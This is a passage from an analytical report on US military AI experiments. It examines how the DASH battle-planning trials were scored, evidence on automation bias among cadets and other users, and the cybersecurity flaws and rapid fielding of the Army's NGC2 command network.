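Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time for "checks and balances". Ohlund said a single fix to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. At least two-thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations therefore had the same cause. Developers can remove many errors at once by fixing such a fault, but if they don't find it, it can spoil a large part of the list a commander receives.

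### The third round: 97% against 48%

The third round began in September 2025. Six companies and a military team again took part, this time with American, Canadian and British operators. They had to plan a whole operation, including supporting aircraft, refuelling and timing. Some problems were standard, such as an air strike or finding new bases for aircraft whose own bases had been attacked. Others were more obscure, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

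*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, a January 2026 release by Henley, reports that 97% of the best AI tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans people made. The AI systems could produce plans in under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes.

The Air Force judged the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Neither Breaking Defense nor Henley identifies the judges, explains what made a plan viable or gives the number of plans scored. It is also unclear whether the judges knew which plans came from software. An officer who has watched a team work on a tool for two weeks may judge the tool's plans more leniently.

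The 97% score is for one tool, and the officials gave no scores for the other six. Finney had said that DASH was meant to show whether the process improved, rather than whether one vendor was better than another. But the published comparison sets the best software against the human average, when an equally selective comparison would use the best human crew.

Picking the best score also tends to pick a lucky one. Suppose all seven tools were equally good and each produced viable plans 90% of the time. If the judges scored 30 plans from each, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one tool had 29 or more viable plans, a score of about 97% or higher. The figure of 30 is hypothetical. With several hundred plans per tool, luck would matter much less.

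Discussing the human score with Breaking Defense, Ohlund acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under pressure, with an hour to solve the problems. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports that senior people also took part. All of them had to work with unclassified approximations of weapons data instead of the real figures they knew.

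The people and the software received the same briefing, about 20 pages ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers. People forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the best tool had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages for its software. Nobody seems to have prepared the material for the people in the same way, and a crew with a well-organised reference sheet might have scored considerably more than 48%.

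Still, software has a real advantage in reliably retrieving facts such as a missile's range, and wartime staffs will also face unfamiliar problems with too little time. The result is decent evidence that well-prepared software can help an overloaded crew with an unfamiliar task, but much weaker evidence that it can help an experienced crew plan an ordinary air strike.

The operators' descriptions of the plans were more modest than the score. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, told Henley that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The judges may have counted a plan as viable even if a battle manager would want to change a fifth of it.

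### What changed between the rounds

| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the possible actions towards an object | Match weapons to a target | Plan the whole operation |
| Software teams | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Reported speed | Decisions seven times faster | Ten plans in about 8 seconds, against three in about 16 minutes | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes |
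| Reported quality | Errors on par with people's | Accuracy on par with people's; one tool about 70% valid | Best tool 97% viable; people 48% |

The 70% and 97% figures come from different tasks, and possibly from different companies, although many companies from the second round returned for the third. The difference between the figures therefore doesn't show that the software improved by 27 percentage points in two months.

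Before the third round, the ABMS team helped the developers by holding sessions with the companies on what the software should produce. The Air Force Research Laboratory had also already planned a week of software development on the same function for September 2024.

A narrow definition of the task probably helped too. Developers can test every part of the answer if they know that the software will receive a target, a list of weapons and each weapon's chance of success, and must return a weapon with its supporting aircraft. A request to "improve battle planning" would leave them to guess what matters. Giving the model a fixed set of verified data also makes it less likely to invent things. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations in the third round.

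In the third round, the simulation could not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Finney told SIGNAL Media that incorporating weather had been important, while Ohlund told Henley it was not a primary focus. Closing an airfield tests whether a plan can adapt to a delay, but not whether the software accounts for an infrared weapon's need for a clear view. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show that the developers had fixed the error Claude described.

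Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

### Chaining the tools together in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the tasks of all three earlier rounds. One tool proposed actions, a second matched weapons to them, and a third added the supporting forces. Different companies built the three tools in each simulation, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed the data between them. Space Force members joined the crews for the first time.

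Errors can accumulate along a chain of steps. If each of three steps is right 97% of the time and nothing catches a mistake, all three will be right about 91% of the time. With 13 such steps, the figure falls to 67%. These figures are illustrative because nobody has published error rates for the individual steps, and a later tool or a person may catch an earlier mistake.

The May experiment produced one of the more useful estimates of speed. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley (2026) reports that Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that they could now complete five or six in that time. This works out at about ten minutes per task. The gain is much smaller than 400-fold, but it describes what a crew could finish rather than how quickly a program could fill a list. The crew also had a week's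 practice by then.

Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions, but he gave no figure for viability (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

Another DASH followed in July 2026. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. New assessment software showed companies and operators the measurements from each run straight away, which should make a before-and-after comparison easier. But Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no results for speed or viability.

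Ohlund said these experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. This is more realistic, but it will make scoring harder. Judges can agree that an aircraft lacks the fuel to reach a target, but they may disagree about whether to risk two tankers to save a damaged ship. If they disagree, a single percentage for "viable" plans won't mean much.

### Three bad plans in a hundred

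If the best tool's 97% viability rate is accurate and each plan's success is independent of the others, the chance that all ten plans in a set are viable is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74%. About 26% of such sets would contain at least one plan that is not viable.

In the second round, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. If 97% of 6,000 solutions were good, about 180 would be bad. At the 70% one tool achieved in that round, 1,800 would be bad. Nobody has reported a tool with both the largest output and the best score.

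People would do much worse on the same assumptions. With a 48% success rate, a set of three human plans would contain at least one bad plan 89% of the time, and all three would be bad 14% of the time. If the third round's figures held in real operations, a commander who picked a plan at random would be far less likely to get a bad one from the software than from people.

The plans are probably not independent, though. A single fix would have removed most of one tool's invalid recommendations, which suggests that bad plans tend to come in batches. In the extreme case, a fault affects either all ten plans or none of them. The chance that the set contains a bad plan then drops from 26% to 3%, but when there is one, the commander has no valid plan to choose. For example, if all ten plans rely on infrared weapons, cloud could undermine all of them.

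The 6,000 solutions to 20 problems average 300 plans per problem. A commander will not read that many and will perhaps see only the top three. If 97% of the plans were good, nine of the 300 would be bad, and three plans drawn at random would include at least one bad plan about 9% of the time.

But the top three are not chosen at random, so the commander's chance of seeing a bad plan depends on how the software ranks the plans. If it tests each one thoroughly and moves the doubtful ones down, the commander may almost never see a bad plan. Ranking by speed or cost may instead move bad plans up, because a plan that leaves out a necessary tanker will look quicker and cheaper than one that includes it. All three top plans could then come from the nine bad ones, even though 97% of the full list was sound.

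Ohlund described to SIGNAL Media a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement in which the computer makes all the recommendations, sorts and prioritises them, and a person makes some final decisions. The ranking therefore removes most of the options before anyone sees them. The commander can reject the three plans on the screen, but he cannot tell whether a plan he would have preferred was ranked 40th.

Checking also uses up much of the time saved. One person would need five hours to check 300 plans at a minute each. One officer spending five minutes on each of the top three would need 15 minutes, almost as long as the staff in the second round took to write three plans themselves. Three officers working in parallel could finish in five minutes, and would start from a wider set of options. The targeting staff in Scarlet Dragon faced the same trade-off between speed and review.

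Ordinary software can do part of the checking. One simple rule could reject every plan that sends an infrared weapon through cloud, and another could add up the fuel. Such rules catch only the faults that somebody has thought of, but they would give the officers more time to look for others. The screen could also list factors left out of the ranking. A note such as "cloud cover not included" beside the top three plans would prompt somebody to call the weather officer.

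DASH could measure how well crews catch faulty machine-written plans. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes research that recommends evaluating algorithms and their users together, with good, mediocre and poor machine performance. The organisers in Las Vegas could include a plan with a known fault among the top three and count how many crews reject it before their time runs out.

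## An experiment on how far cadets and civilians follow a machine's advice

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran a simpler test of whether future US Army officers reject faulty advice. They asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft, gave them advice that was often wrong, and counted how often they followed it. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians had all attended university and were no older than 25.

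About 45% of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey. They took a median of 12 minutes and received a bonus worth 0.1% of the points in a compulsory course.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using a guide to the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They began with five practice rounds, with feedback and no time limit. In the next ten rounds, they had ten or seven seconds for each aircraft. The picture showed enough to identify the aircraft in the first five of these rounds, but hid one feature entirely in the last five, which were harder.

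After giving a first answer, a participant usually received advice from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep the answer or change it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of adviser and whether its advice was right. They described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing.

With this design, the advice was right only about half the time, no better than chance, and the well-tested advisers were right no more often than the others. Participants could not learn either fact from the descriptions.

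Kahn and colleagues counted it as automation bias when a participant gave up a correct answer for the AI's incorrect one. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could have checked the advice against the picture. They counted it as algorithm aversion when the AI was right and the participant didn't switch to its answer.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
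| Automation bias, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Algorithm aversion, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The estimates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians are the most useful for judging over-reliance, because they cover only rounds with wrong advice. They also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to make an error by following the machine's advice, though their estimate is based on only 20 cases.

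With two possible answers, a civilian with a practice score of 52% is almost guessing and loses little by taking advice. The gap remained after the adjustment, which should remove some of this problem.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI probably explain the gap, but they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets knew more about AI and were more sceptical of it. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the reverse was true of the civilians. Yet in the statistical model, knowledge of AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets also differed from the civilians in ways the model didn't include, such as nationality, and they took the survey three years later, when AI tools were much more familiar.

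### Too much aversion in the count

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were far more prone to aversion than to automation bias. But their count of aversion appears to include every unchanged answer after correct advice, even when the advice agreed with the participant's first answer.

The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been correct in about 258 of them. If their first answers were as good as in practice, the advice agreed with them in about 200 of those rounds, leaving nothing to change. Cadets would then have refused advice that would have corrected a mistake in only about 30 of the 229 recorded cases. This is a rough estimate, but 30 is much closer than 229 to the 20 cases of automation bias. For the same reason, the similar percentages for cadets and civilians don't show that the two groups were equally averse to the advice.

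Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate participants' distrust of the machine from confidence in their own answer. They also could not measure errors of omission.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two advisers. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and testing is normally a good reason to trust a system more. In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. The cadets responded to a claim about testing, and would presumably respond the same way to a false one.

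### When following a wrong machine is sensible

A person who follows wrong advice isn't necessarily biased. Suppose an analyst has to identify 100 vehicles, 80 in the open and 20 under trees. On her own, she correctly identifies 80% in both places, for a total of 80. The machine correctly identifies 78 in the open but only 10 under the trees, for a total of 88.

If she can use only one method for every vehicle, she should follow the machine, because she will then make 12 mistakes instead of 20. Ten of those 12 will be under the trees. She can do better by following the machine in the open and using her own judgment under the trees, which gives 94 correct answers.

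When she accepts one of the machine's two wrong labels in the open, her decision is reasonable even though the label is wrong. Accepting a wrong label under the trees is automation bias if she knew, or could have known, that the machine does badly there. She could not learn this from an overall accuracy figure of 88%. To tell the two kinds of error apart, a researcher needs the accuracy of both the person and the machine for each kind of case.

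By this standard, the West Point test was odd. A cadet who was right 77% of the time had little reason to defer to an adviser who was right half the time, and a cadet who ignored every adviser would have scored zero for automation bias. The test therefore can't show whether cadets would make good use of a machine that was right 95% of the time, which is closer to what an army would want to buy.

### A little knowledge, and what officers say they trust

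The 702 civilians were part of a larger experiment with 9,000 adults. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) had used that experiment to study how knowing about AI affects people's response to its advice. It combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience with it in one index. People at the bottom of the index had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with somewhat more background in AI, then fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

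The measure included changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so it captures reliance on the machine rather than bias. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

The cadets' low rate of switching fits the upper end of that curve. A simpler explanation could also be that people who are good at a task change their answers less. In the larger survey, people with perfect practice scores switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

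Officers further into their careers also say that accuracy matters to them. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in imaginary military AI systems, each described by nine features. On a scale from zero to one, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust was also higher when people shared control with the machine (0.68) than when it was fully autonomous (0.59). The number of civilians at risk had the largest effect, and average trust fell to 0.47 when that number was highest.

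Lushenko argues that these answers contradict the idea that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. The answers show that officers have sensible standards, but Lushenko told them how precise each system was. A staff officer looking at a yellow box in Maven may not have that figure, and may apply those standards less carefully after reviewing two hundred boxes.

### Israeli and Australian soldiers

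Two other experiments with military personnel also found little sign of over-reliance. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes one that Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, using a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part. They approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

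*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 81 Australian officer cadets watched videos through the sight of a remote gun and decided whether to shoot. Some videos carried AI-style labels, which could be right or wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference. In one set of videos, the cadets made many more wrong decisions when the person on screen held a camera instead of a rifle, and even correct labels did not measurably help.

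The cadets knew from their briefing that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. The experiment also had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect.

### Why radiologists did worse

Doctors have followed wrong advice far more often than these soldiers did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. On those, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced.

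The difference probably has more to do with the task than with character. A cadet can compare a wing with a picture in a few seconds, whereas even specialists find mammograms hard to read. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to check. The West Point result may therefore apply reasonably well to an analyst checking a yellow box against a clear photograph, but it is a much weaker guide to how a staff treats a summary of 200 reports or a ranked list of plans, which take far longer to check.

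The radiologists also had time to learn to trust the machine, though only over ten images. A headquarters may use the same software for months and see it make few obvious mistakes. Ten rounds with an adviser that is wrong half the time can't reproduce that experience.

### Time pressure, rank and fatigue

The aircraft task included some time pressure. In the larger survey, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which suggests that difficulty makes people rely more on the AI. But a wrong answer had no consequences, and 12 minutes is too short to tire anyone. Lushenko likewise says his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

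The experiment also left out the effect of rank, because each cadet decided alone, with no superior waiting for the answer. In a headquarters, a captain may doubt a label after a colonel has already briefed it to the general, and correcting it takes some courage. Procedures can also require operators to rely on the machine, as the training of Patriot crews did. Kahn and colleagues treat such reliance as a failure by the organisation rather than by the operator, and suggest studying it in experiments with whole teams.

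A classroom test can still show whether people notice an error under easy conditions. If they miss it there, people in a busy command post are unlikely to do better. But people who catch an error in a classroom may still miss it in a command post, so the cadets' 8.3% should not serve as an estimate for wartime.

### Training, explanations and confidence

The radiologists' results suggest that job experience reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a stronger effect among radiology residents, whose odds of automation bias were about 90% lower with more advanced training, but the sample was very small, at 20 residents. Both studies concern skill at reading scans. Teaching people about AI is a different remedy, and the survey of 9,000 people gives some reason to worry that a short course could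 make users who know little about AI overconfident.

Explaining a machine's advice does not always help people judge it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. Other research found that explanations can make people accept wrong advice more often. The detail that made the Israeli soldiers more willing to use the software might therefore lead them to accept more good targets, more bad ones or both.

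Showing a model's confidence scores carries a similar risk. The cadets' response to the words "extensive testing" suggests that users will adjust their trust when they see a sign that a system is reliable. But if a model often gives high scores to wrong labels, displaying the scores will lead users to trust those labels.

### Judging first, pausing and planting errors

A more promising method is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *AI Watchdog* reports that such measures, known as cognitive forcing, reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. Everyone in the West Point experiment answered first, so it can't show whether doing so reduced bias. That design may partly explain the low rate of bias it found, whereas software in a headquarters often shows the label together with the picture.

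The method doesn't always work, and users may dislike it. Three forcing measures failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which asking people why the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance, but the most effective measures were often the most frustrating.

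*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a short delay, which is easier to impose. Participants had to wait ten seconds before deciding whenever their trust in the AI rose above eight out of ten. This reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, a ten-second "AI is thinking" message before the advice did not help. In a targeting cell with 72 seconds for each decision, a ten-second pause would take up about a seventh of the time.

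Less evidence supports the use of planned errors in drills. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training doctors with deliberately wrong AI advice and having them make a first assessment without the machine, but it does not test whether such drills work.

A military trial would be fairly simple to organise. Half the crews could train with planted errors and half without, and all could then take the same test several weeks later, some of them after a night shift. The organisers would need to count the good recommendations each crew rejected as well as the bad ones it caught. Otherwise, a crew that had only learned to distrust the machine would get the best score.

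## The US Army's security warning about its new command network

In September 2025 a US Army official warned that intruders might get into the Army's newest command network and stay there unnoticed. An enemy who did so could plant wrong information, much as the West Point researchers planted wrong advice to see whether cadets would follow it.

The Army is building Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) to link soldiers, sensors, weapons and commanders through shared data. Its older systems each served a single function, such as artillery or logistics. In July 2025 the Army awarded $99.6 million over 11 months for a prototype to a team led by Anduril, a California company that makes drones and military software (US Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). Anduril's partners included Palantir and Microsoft. The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado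 was to test the prototype. Lockheed Martin later led a second team that built another version for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii.

*Army Modernization* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit, describes NGC2 as having four layers. Radios and satellite links carry the data, computers store it, a common data layer organises it, and soldiers use it through applications such as maps and planning tools. The applications come from many companies but all draw on the same data.

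### Everyone could open everything

Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed the warning on 5 September, seven weeks after the Army announced the contract. He was also the prototype's authorising official, the person who decides whether a system may run on Army networks. The internal memo leaked within a month. Stone (2025) reported its findings for Reuters in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*.

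Chiulli found that any authorised user could reach every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or job. Armed forces normally require both a clearance for the level of secrecy and a reason to see the particular information. On the prototype, a supply clerk with a secret clearance could have looked up where a reconnaissance team was hiding, even though she had no need to know.

The command network's lack of role-based access control conflicted with the Pentagon's "zero trust" principles, under which a system keeps checking what users may do after they log in, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*. Role-based access control limits each soldier to the information needed for the job. Without it, an enemy who captured one unlocked tablet or recruited one soldier could get the whole division's plans.

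The Army wants NGC2 to share data that used to stay in separate systems, so limiting access can also do harm. An artillery officer who can't see the hidden reconnaissance team might shell it. One solution is to show him a no-fire area without telling him who is there, but somebody has to work out such rules for every kind of data.

### No record of who did what

The prototype also had no log of what users did. Such a log typically records which account opened or changed an entry, when, and from which device. Chiulli warned that any user could misuse classified information and leave no trace.

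Missing logs also make mistakes on the map harder to correct. Suppose the map shows a bridge as intact at 09:00 and as destroyed at 09:40, so the division sends a column on a 30-kilometre detour. At noon a patrol drives across the bridge. With a log, the staff could find the account that made the change, ask its owner why, and check everything else that account altered that morning. Without one, they can't tell a typing mistake from sabotage, and they don't know which other entries to doubt. If the map has 2,000 entries, rechecking them all at two minutes each would take about 67 hours.

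Fogarty had the Aegis tapes to show what happened on the Vincennes. If a mistaken strike had been planned on the early NGC2 prototype, investigators might have recovered the map the commander saw, but they would have struggled to find out who had put the target on it.

### Unchecked applications

The prototype ran third-party applications that had not gone through the Army's security assessment. One contained 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three more, still under review, each had over 200 flaws that needed assessment.

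A list of 200 flaws could shrink to a handful that matter. Scanning tools flag every known weakness in a program and its third-party components, and many are harmless because the program never uses the affected code. The 25 high-severity flaws are harder to dismiss, since an attacker needs only one that works.

Pomerleau first reported the story for Breaking Defense in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. He quotes Chiulli, who saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight or a process for adding them.

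### Why the memo feared an undetected intruder

Chiulli wrote that the likelihood of an adversary gaining "persistent undetectable access" meant the Army had to treat NGC2 as "very high risk". That is the top level on the five-level scale that US agencies commonly use for computer security, which combines how likely an attack is to succeed with how much damage it would do. None of the published passages reports a break-in.

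The three problems make one another worse. An attacker could get in through a flaw in an application, reach everything else because access is not limited, and go unnoticed because there are no logs. "Persistent" means the attacker could come back at any time, perhaps for months.

An intruder who could read the data would learn where the division was and what it planned. One who could also change the data might do more damage. When a screen goes blank, commanders know they have a problem and switch to paper maps and the radio. They get no such warning if an intruder moves an enemy battery on the map to three kilometres west of its real position. They would shell an empty field and might send a column into range of guns they thought they had destroyed.

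A careful intruder would therefore change very little. A drone could show that the position was false, but only if its video reached the staff by a route the intruder did not control. Links from an AI summary to its sources would not expose the change, because they would lead to the falsified entry.

### The replies

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found any vulnerabilities in its platform. This does not necessarily contradict Chiulli, because the flaws he counted were in third-party applications, and the problems with access and logs concerned the whole network.

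Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, did not dispute the findings. He told Reuters on 3 October that many of the problems had taken only days or weeks to fix and that he thought just one application still had vulnerabilities. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) quotes a statement in which he said the Army's streamlined process had helped the contractor "put mitigations in place". A mitigation can be a full repair or a stopgap, such as disconnecting a faulty application.

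Army officials also said the fixes had allowed an exercise to go ahead "without delay" on 15 September, ten days after the memo, dev.ua reports. According to Garciga, one application still had known vulnerabilities 18 days after the exercise.

Two news organisations saw the memo, so its contents are well established, and the Army accepted that the problems were real. The evidence for the fixes comes from the Army and its contractor. GAO's auditors followed the project until August 2026 but focused on its schedule and cost. They cite a report by the Army's own test command on an exercise in January and February 2026. The report found progress in all four layers and listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the tasks for later tests.

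DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's independent test office, has no separate entry for NGC2. The omission is not very surprising, because the report covers the year to September 2025, when the prototype was only about ten weeks old. An earlier DOT&E report, *CPCE/TSI*, judged the newer version of the Army's older command-post software "cyber survivable" compared with the previous one, but officers moving from that software to NGC2 have no equivalent finding to consult.

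### From Colorado to the Mojave Desert

The 4th Infantry Division added functions to its NGC2 prototype during the Ivy Sting exercises, held about every six weeks. Breaking Defense's *What’s next for Army’s ambitious Next Gen C2 effort* (2025) reports that after three exercises, nobody had yet tried NGC2 with soldiers manoeuvring under electronic attack. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, planned to bring in red teams, which play the enemy, to see whether they could detect and target the division by its signals.

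Congress's final defence bill for fiscal 2026 contained a clause to withhold half of NGC2's funding until the Army supplied more information, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Congress also wanted the National Security Agency to certify the encryption. Encryption keeps an enemy from reading intercepted radio traffic, but it does little to stop someone who has logged in with a stolen account, because the system decrypts the data for them as it would for any other user.

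In May 2026 the division ran a larger exercise, Ivy Mass, with more than 160 field computers, 2,500 devices and 40 applications, according to Ceder (2026), in *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system*. The soldiers worked through simulated cyber and electronic attacks, which the US Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) describes as based on real threats. The Army's statement does not mention how many attacks succeeded or how quickly the staff noticed them.

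The same statement, on 22 June, announced that both divisions would move to one common data baseline. Anduril leads it, with Palantir and a smaller company, Raft. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin lost the competition for the data layer but still runs the 25th Division's system as a whole. With a single baseline, one repair can protect every division and reviewers have one design to examine instead of two, but any flaw they miss will also be in every division.

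The largest trial, Project Convergence-Capstone 6, took place at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. About 10,000 soldiers took part over ten days, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Soldiers found the live tracking of friendly positions useful. But equipment overheated, and some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Connections also dropped fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed.

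Others kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use the tablets. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) lists this among the things that did not go perfectly, but it was good for security because a hacker cannot alter a whiteboard, and a difference between the board and the tablet gives someone a reason to call and ask.

### What had changed since the memo

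Army officials told Axios about several precautions that answer parts of Chiulli's memo. The table compares his findings with what officials later made public.

| Problem in September 2025 | What officials reported later |
|---|---|
| Every user could open all data | Applications split between a secret version and a sensitive but unclassified one; no details of limits within each |
| No record of users' actions | Monitoring that isolates an application when it behaves oddly; no details of user logs |
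| Applications without an Army security assessment | Code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before any application goes into use |
| Serious flaws in some applications | Many problems fixed within days or weeks; one application still vulnerable in early October 2025 |

The checks on applications have improved most clearly. There is less evidence that logging has improved, because a program can monitor an application for odd behaviour without recording which officer moved a symbol on the map.

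During recent testing, the monitoring detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators looked for signs of an attack. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel, who told Axios about the incident, did not say what they found. Quarantine protects the rest of the network, but it also takes the application away from its users. If a false alarm shuts down the artillery planning tool during a battle, the gunners lose it just as they would if an enemy had disabled it.

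Ellis described another conflict between security and ease of use. An early version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pressed the suppliers to change it, and soldiers now log in once while other checks run in the background. People who find a login unbearable tend to share accounts or leave the device unlocked. If several soldiers share an account, no one can tell which of them changed the map, even from a complete log.

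### Ready to scale

On 29 July, the day the trial ended, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to scale. Ellis called it "functional but not optimized" in the US Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the biggest risk to national security was moving too slowly.

Ellis later said in AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says* that the volume of artillery and other fire had risen by 60% and that the division needed less than four minutes to process each target. He credited better targeting and use of data, but he did not say what he was comparing the 60% with, and neither figure measures security.

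Early review arguably worked. The Army's own official found the problems within two months, in a prototype in Colorado rather than a wartime headquarters. He described them bluntly, his superior accepted them, and the Army began scanning applications before use. The warning does not seem to have hurt his career, since the US Army's *U.S. Army Chief Information Officer* page lists Chiulli as acting head of the office.

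But the Army was already running applications when Chiulli wrote that it had not checked them, and he blamed a rush. Something similar happened in 2026, when the Army chose its common data baseline a month before the trial that was supposed to complete the testing. It then declared the system "ready to scale" on the trial's last day, before its test command could have finished analysing the results. Earlier exercises may have given leaders good reasons, and "ready to scale" does not mean finished. Still, the Army decided to expand the system before any published evidence showed that an intruder could no longer hide in the network. The public record suggests that the review came early enough to catch the flaws but had little visible influence on how fast the Army fielded the system.

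Driscoll's argument for speed has some merit, because soldiers waiting for NGC2 must keep using separate systems that share data poorly. GAO reports a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, and Driscoll told senators in May that he wanted all the divisions to have it within two or three years. A faster schedule would bring the benefits to more units sooner, but it would also expose them sooner to any flaws the reviewers had missed.

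The Army has begun expanding NGC2. On 30 September it gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, starting with I Corps, which commands troops across the Pacific (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). In October it announced $93.6 million for nine companies to write more applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). Each application will need the checks that were missing in September 2025. I Corps hopes to have NGC2 throughout its units by the end of fiscal 2027, but its commander says that depends on funding, and Congress had not yet settled the budget (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

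Security will be harder for I Corps than in Colorado because its units may be thousands of miles apart and lose their connections for long periods. If headquarters learns that a tablet has been captured, it can cancel the tablet's access to the network. But a tablet that is offline won't receive the order to lock, and whoever holds it may still be able to read the data stored on it. Activity logs also arrive late when units are offline. If a battalion is cut off for six hours, headquarters may receive six hours of map changes at once and have to decide whether to trust them before anyone has read the log.

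## What is tested before a command system is used

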